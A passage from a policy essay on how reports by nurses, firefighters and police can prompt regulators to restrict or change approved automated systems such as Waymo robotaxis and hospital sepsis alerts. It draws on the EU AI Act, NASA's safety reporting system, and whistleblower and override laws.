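On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents that prompted the review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no tickets involving school buses since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). A later update may have solved the problem, although schools were closed for part of that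 time.

Official approval probably had little to do with Waymo's refusal. In autumn 2025 Texas did not yet require a state permit for driverless cars, so the company had no state safety finding to cite against the district. It trusted its own assessment and had a commercial interest in refusing. State law weakened the district's position by barring local governments from regulating driverless cars, so the district could only ask. But its complaints led to a recall within weeks, which the San Francisco reports had not. The district had video of each pass, the cars had broken a simple rule, and NHTSA could treat the behaviour as a defect.

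### Notices instead of tickets

In September 2025, a police officer in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not ticket it, according to AutoSpies. California had already passed a law to close this gap. The DMV adopted the detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and they took effect on 1 July.

A police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) allows the officer to tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming. According to Wheelfront, the company must send the DMV details within 72 hours, or within 24 if the violation is serious. The notice carries no fine. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV investigates and decides what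 the company must fix, and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if it can't fix the problem.

This solves part of the problem that San Francisco's firefighters faced in 2023. A notice creates an official record, requires the company to supply information and goes to the agency that controls the permit. The commission would have struggled to call a file of such notices anecdotal. However, only a peace officer can issue one, so a firefighter whose engine is stuck behind a robotaxi has to find a police officer or rely on the fire department's own reports. A school bus driver is in the same position.

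The 2024 law behind the notices also lets emergency officials send companies an electronic message to keep their cars out of an area, and gives the companies two minutes to direct their fleets accordingly. This is close to what the city had asked for in August 2023. Such a measure is still needed. In spring 2026, as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin, according to *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026).

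In October 2026, California added a fine for companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). San Francisco officials had told the commission that a fire can double in size in one minute, so the fine covers only the worst delays.

It is unclear from press coverage how often police have used the notices. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that on 10 November 2026 a camera filmed a Waymo car trying to get around highway patrol vehicles on a San Francisco freeway. It is unclear whether police issued a notice. Another Waymo car drove through the city that day with a parking ticket stuck to its windscreen.

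A week later the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV let the cars stay on other roads, but it had now narrowed the conditions it had approved, which the commission had declined to do in 2023. Waymo responded by suspending freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California DMV has no authority.

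## Rules that keep complaints effective after approval

California's DMV could restrict Waymo's cars without banning them because its permits specify where a car may drive itself. Few of the people who complained about the other machines could rely on an approval that worked this way. Five kinds of rule would help them: approvals that state how often a system is wrong, a required way to override it, reporting outside the employer's chain of command, protection from retaliation, and approvals that can be suspended or changed in response to user reports. Each already exists somewhere, usually in a weaker form than workers need.

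### Stating error rates and testing people with the machine

A nurse whose complaint is met with "the system is approved" can answer more easily if the approval states what it covers and how often the system is wrong. The FDA's clearance of Bayesian Health's sepsis alert does part of this by listing patients for whom nobody has validated it. Under the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems will also have to include accuracy for specific groups of people in their technical documentation (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The same requirement for pulse oximeters would have exposed the higher rate of missed low oxygen in patients with dark skin, which an overall accuracy figure hid.

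Results from testing a machine alone can still mislead, because patients depend on the decision of the person using it. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues reported that radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with such software and 87.3% without it, across hundreds of thousands of American mammograms. Regulators can check for this problem before approval by testing the same users with and without the machine. The FDA already asks for such comparisons for some radiology software. Since 2013 the FAA has required makers of new airliner designs to show that trained crews can use the cockpit equipment safely and manage their own mistakes.

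There is some evidence that testing prevents recalls. In a study of recalled AI devices described by MedTech Dive, devices whose makers had validated them on patient data had fewer recalls. About 43% of all recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, which suggests that testing could have found many of the faults beforehand. But makers that run validation studies may also be more careful in other ways, so validation probably explains only part of the difference.

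An error rate measured before approval may also be wrong for a particular hospital, since the same software can perform differently from one hospital to another, as Epic's sepsis model did. Each hospital therefore has to keep measuring its own error rate and tell staff the results.

### A required way to override or stop the system

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between a system's maker and the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse the output. Those people must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

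The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of organisations, such as hospitals, that use high-risk AI systems. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think a system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the maker or distributor without undue delay. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

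A similar duty to keep logs would have helped the Therac-25's users, whose machines kept no detailed record. It might have helped Seema Misra less, because disputes about a system can last much longer than six months. Her trial began more than five years after her first shortfall.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The first were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A system that enters service before its start date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that installs a sepsis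 alert in July 2028 could use it for years without having to comply with Article 26.

Article 14 also requires makers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this will achieve much. Makers control the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on users' workload, training and accountability, which employers control. Makers may also treat a printed warning as enough. The duty would be hard to enforce, since one bad decision rarely proves bias and the correct decision may be in dispute. The most practical evidence would be an expert's review of working conditions, which could use time stamps to show, for example, that a nurse had three seconds to consider each alert. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. They also argue that Article 26 plausibly implies a duty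 for employers to address the bias.

The power to override can also exist formally but not in practice. Senator Ed Markey, quoted by MeriTalk, describes nurses who can't override software "without the permission of a supervisor who is three floors away". A hospital could arguably satisfy Article 26 by naming that supervisor as the overseer.

The Act has no record yet, so the closest evidence comes from hospitals that let any employee stop unsafe work. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adopted such a rule in 2002, copying Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the production line. Its staff raised thousands of alerts in the following years, and its liability costs fell. This shows that a hospital can give every employee this power and keep running, but it doesn't prove that the rule made patients safer, because the hospital was changing much else at the time.

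### Reporting outside the chain of command

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Warnings also failed to pass between hospitals using the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, until their physicists formed a user group.

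The FAA responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes their names before it shares or publishes a report. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally will not fine them or suspend their licence for it, as long as it has not found them in violation in the previous five years. This immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

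NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. NASA can send urgent warnings to the FAA, manufacturers and airlines, but it can't make anyone act on them. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, several American pilots reported concerns about the aircraft. One captain called it "unconscionable" that pilots were flying the MAX without adequate training or documentation. The aircraft stayed in service until the second crash, four months later.

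The FDA's system for medical devices relies much more on the companies whose products are under suspicion. A 1990 law first required American hospitals to report. They must tell the FDA within ten working days about a death that a device may have contributed to, but they normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The manufacturer then decides whether an event meets the legal test for a report to the FDA, and usually has 30 days to send one. Nurses and patients can write to the FDA directly, but they get no immunity for doing so.

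Adverse event reports to the FDA capture AI faults especially poorly. Of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2023, only 36 had any such reports. Babic and colleagues reviewed about 950 devices in 2025 and found that most reports concerned only two, according to StarFish Medical, a medical device design company. Even a detailed report may not show whether the AI was at fault. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes lawsuits by two stroke victims over TruDi, a surgical navigation system whose maker had added AI. The current owner replied that the reports to the FDA show only that TruDi was used in an operation where an adverse event occurred.

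StarFish Medical points out that if a maker promises its software will detect 85% of cancers, one missed cancer is not a malfunction. Suppose the software detects only 75%. A hospital with 20 cancer patients would expect five misses instead of three, but software that performed exactly as promised would still miss five or more about 17% of the time. If 20 such hospitals pooled their results, they would expect 100 misses among 400 patients instead of 60, a gap that chance would almost never produce. A national body that received all their reports, along with the number of patients each had scanned, could therefore easily prove a fault that no single hospital could.

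A confidential reporting system for hospital AI would therefore need a count of how often people use each AI tool, which NASA's system lacks. Without such counts, a regulator can call the reports anecdotes, as San Francisco's firefighters found.

### Protection from retaliation

A law that Congress passed in 2000 bars American airlines from punishing employees for reporting violations of air safety rules. A punished employee has 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor and needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This helps workers because the employer knows why it acted and holds most of the documents. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended the protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

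The law can protect people who report safety problems, but it can take years. In January 2016 the Delta pilot Karlene Petitt gave her managers a report on safety problems at the airline, and Delta sent her for a psychiatric examination. Nearly five years after her report, a Labor Department judge found that this was retaliation and awarded her $500,000. The law protects only reports that relate to violations of safety rules or standards. A pilot who reports that an approved design is frightening to fly may therefore have to find a rule that it breaks, and the approval may specifically allow the dangerous feature.

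Markey's *Right to Override Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would use the same burden of proof for clinicians who override AI. Health professionals could override software whenever they judged it appropriate for the patient, and employers could not respond by dismissing or disciplining them, or by giving them worse shifts or a bad performance review. Each employer would need a committee on such software that met every three months and had at least as many ordinary staff as managers. Fines could reach $76,987 for a first violation and ten times that for repeated ones, and clinicians could also sue.

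The bill has not advanced since its introduction on 9 October 2025. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists it as pending in the Senate health committee, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

California came closer. Its legislature passed two bills on the subject in 2026. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which the nurses' union had sponsored, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The law requires health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgement when software informs their care. The same day, he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers who overrode the software. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had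 pushed for. The two that Newsom vetoed would both have protected health workers.

The dispute over AB 2575 was about accountability. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* objected that the bill would stop a hospital from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". Committee members at a state licensing board, the Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), also worried that it might free employees of any professional accountability. Legislators then amended the bill so that an employer could not punish a worker solely for an override, and the worker still had to meet the normal standard of care. Under that wording, a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment.

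The amendment created a different problem because someone would have to decide whether an override met the standard of care, and the bill sent retaliation complaints to California's Labor Commissioner. Newsom objected that such clinical questions were beyond that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). His objection to having the Labor Commissioner decide was reasonable, and giving these questions to a panel of nurses and doctors could have addressed it.

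According to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*, the vetoed bill would also have stopped software makers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the software was the real cause of the harm. Nonalgorithmic notes that Newsom's message did not discuss this provision. Without it, a company can still try to blame a nurse for following the software, even if her employer told her to.

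Melissa Beebe, the Californian nurse who feared discipline if she wrongly overrode a sepsis alert, is only partly better off. Her hospital must preserve her independent judgement, but a proposal to ban hospitals from punishing nurses for using that judgement did not become law. Her protection is much clearer if she reports the software, because an older California law forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about patient safety. That law presumes retaliation if the hospital acts against them within 120 days of the complaint.

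### Approval that reports can suspend or change

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires companies to keep meeting conditions after their vehicles are authorised. A company must take responsibility for how its vehicles drive, and they must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government must monitor how the vehicles perform and look into incidents that might call for action against the company. It can require police forces and local authorities to report such incidents. It can then fine the company, order changes, or vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

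The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent similar ones, without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. It makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold information the Act requires. Cruise's failure to tell officials that its car had dragged a woman shows why regulators need this rule.

There is little evidence yet of how the British system performs. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with small trials of taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The Act sets no deadline for answering a firefighter or passenger who complains, so a report could still go unanswered while the vehicle stays on the road.

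A hospital can suspend a system much faster than a national regulator can. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because Covid patients were causing spurious alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described the decision in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The hospital had a committee responsible for clinical AI, with the authority to switch the model off.

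Suspension can also be too drastic. If a fault affects only some patients, correcting the software may be better than suspending it, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes each expected change, how it will be tested and its likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

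This could make complaints more useful, because a maker could respond to one in weeks. But the maker decides which changes to include in its plan, and nothing obliges it to make them when nurses complain. The FDA could ask makers to state in these plans how many reports of the same fault would trigger a correction or a pause. Improved software also has to reach the wards, but many hospitals kept the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after the second came out.

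### When the system is more accurate than the worker

All five rules encourage people to challenge machines, and people often do so wrongly. In a 2024 experiment, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored about the same as those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some of this gap may reflect how the doctors used the system rather than decisions to reject its answers.

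Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues tested disagreement more directly in an experiment with 180 radiologists, reported in 2023. An AI's predictions were more accurate than those of most of the radiologists, yet showing them the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, but tended to make them worse than the AI's own when the AI was better. AI has improved greatly since these experiments, so the objection is stronger now.

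It is a good argument against letting everyone override everything. It is a much weaker argument against reporting, because a report doesn't change the patient's treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and is right 95% of the time. A nurse is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 1,850 cases:

- The AI is right and the nurse wrong: 10,000 × 0.95 × 0.15 = 1,425
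- The nurse is right and the AI wrong: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.85 = 425

If the nurse's view always prevails, errors rise from 500 to 1,500. If she can only report disagreements, errors stay at 500, and her reports include 425 of them, or 85%. She is wrong in 77% of the disagreements, but an employer who punished her for that would lose the best available record of the AI's mistakes.

A second opinion can turn some of those reports into better treatment. Suppose a doctor reviews all 1,850 disagreements and decides 90% of them correctly. The doctor will make 185 errors, and the AI and nurse will both be wrong in another 75 cases, for a total of 260 errors, about half as many as the AI makes alone. Disputed cases may be unusually hard, but the review reduces errors as long as the doctor gets more than 77% of them right. Nurses and AI probably make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce the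 benefit.

The right to report and the right to override therefore need different conditions. Anyone who honestly suspects a fault should be free to report it, however accurate the system is and however often they have been wrong before. The right to override should depend on how often overrides prove correct and on the harm each kind of mistake causes. A nurse needs more freedom to withhold a dose that could kill a patient than to cancel a harmless blood test. She should also be able to pause a dangerous step while waiting for a second opinion. Adam Hart, who wanted to withhold a large dose of fluid from a dialysis patient, needed only a few minutes to consult a doctor.

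This distinction also weakens the case for the Right to Override Act in its present form. The bill would forbid hospitals to share data on any named clinician's overrides, except in lawsuits and some other cases. This would protect nurses from managers who count overrides to punish them, but it could also conceal that a doctor regularly rejects correct advice. A better rule would let a clinical panel see the names but withhold them from the managers who set pay and shifts.

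### A hospital alert and an automated bus

The five rules could apply to both a hospital's sepsis alert and a driverless city bus. The recipients and deadlines are proposals, and current law requires none of them in this form.

| What happens | Who must answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse disputes a sepsis alert | The doctor on duty | 15 minutes |
| A nurse reports a possible fault in the alert system | The hospital's patient safety office | 1 day to acknowledge, 14 days to explain |
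| Several reports suggest the same fault | The hospital's AI committee | 3 days to decide whether to suspend the system |
| A firefighter needs the bus to move | The bus company's remote operator | 30 seconds to reply, 2 minutes to move it |
| Anyone reports dangerous driving by the bus | The transport regulator | 14 days, or 1 day if someone was hurt |

The hospital would display its own rates of false alarms and missed cases next to each alert. If a nurse disputed an alert, the software would pause any step that could injure the patient, such as a large dose of fluid, while blood tests went ahead. Dutta and colleagues cite an estimate that a 15-minute wait would raise mortality by about 1% if the patient did have sepsis. If the doctor didn't reply in time, the dispute would go to a more senior doctor.

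Each dispute would automatically become a report to the patient safety office, which would not answer to the ward's managers. Nurses would also report patients whom the software had missed. The office would remove the nurse's name from every report and send it, with the number of patients the software had scored, to a national body modelled on NASA's system. The AI committee could suspend the alert in one ward or for one group of patients, and the hospital would then have to notify the maker and the FDA. If the hospital disciplined a nurse within 120 days of a report, it would have to prove that it had another reason.

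The bus would need a permit that listed its routes, speeds and weather limits, and its operator would publish how often it stopped unexpectedly. Article 14 of the AI Act would not protect its passengers directly, because the Act leaves the detailed rules for vehicles to separate legislation, as it now does for machinery (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The permit would therefore have to require a stop button inside the bus and another that emergency workers could reach from outside. Pressing either would make the bus stop at the nearest safe place, since an immediate halt on a railway crossing could be worse than the original fault.

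Passengers, firefighters, police officers and the company's own staff could all report the bus directly to the regulator. The company would have three days to hand over the logs and complete video, or one day if someone was hurt. After an injury, or a second report of the same dangerous behaviour, the regulator would have to decide within a day whether to suspend the route, and publish its reasons if it let the bus keep running.
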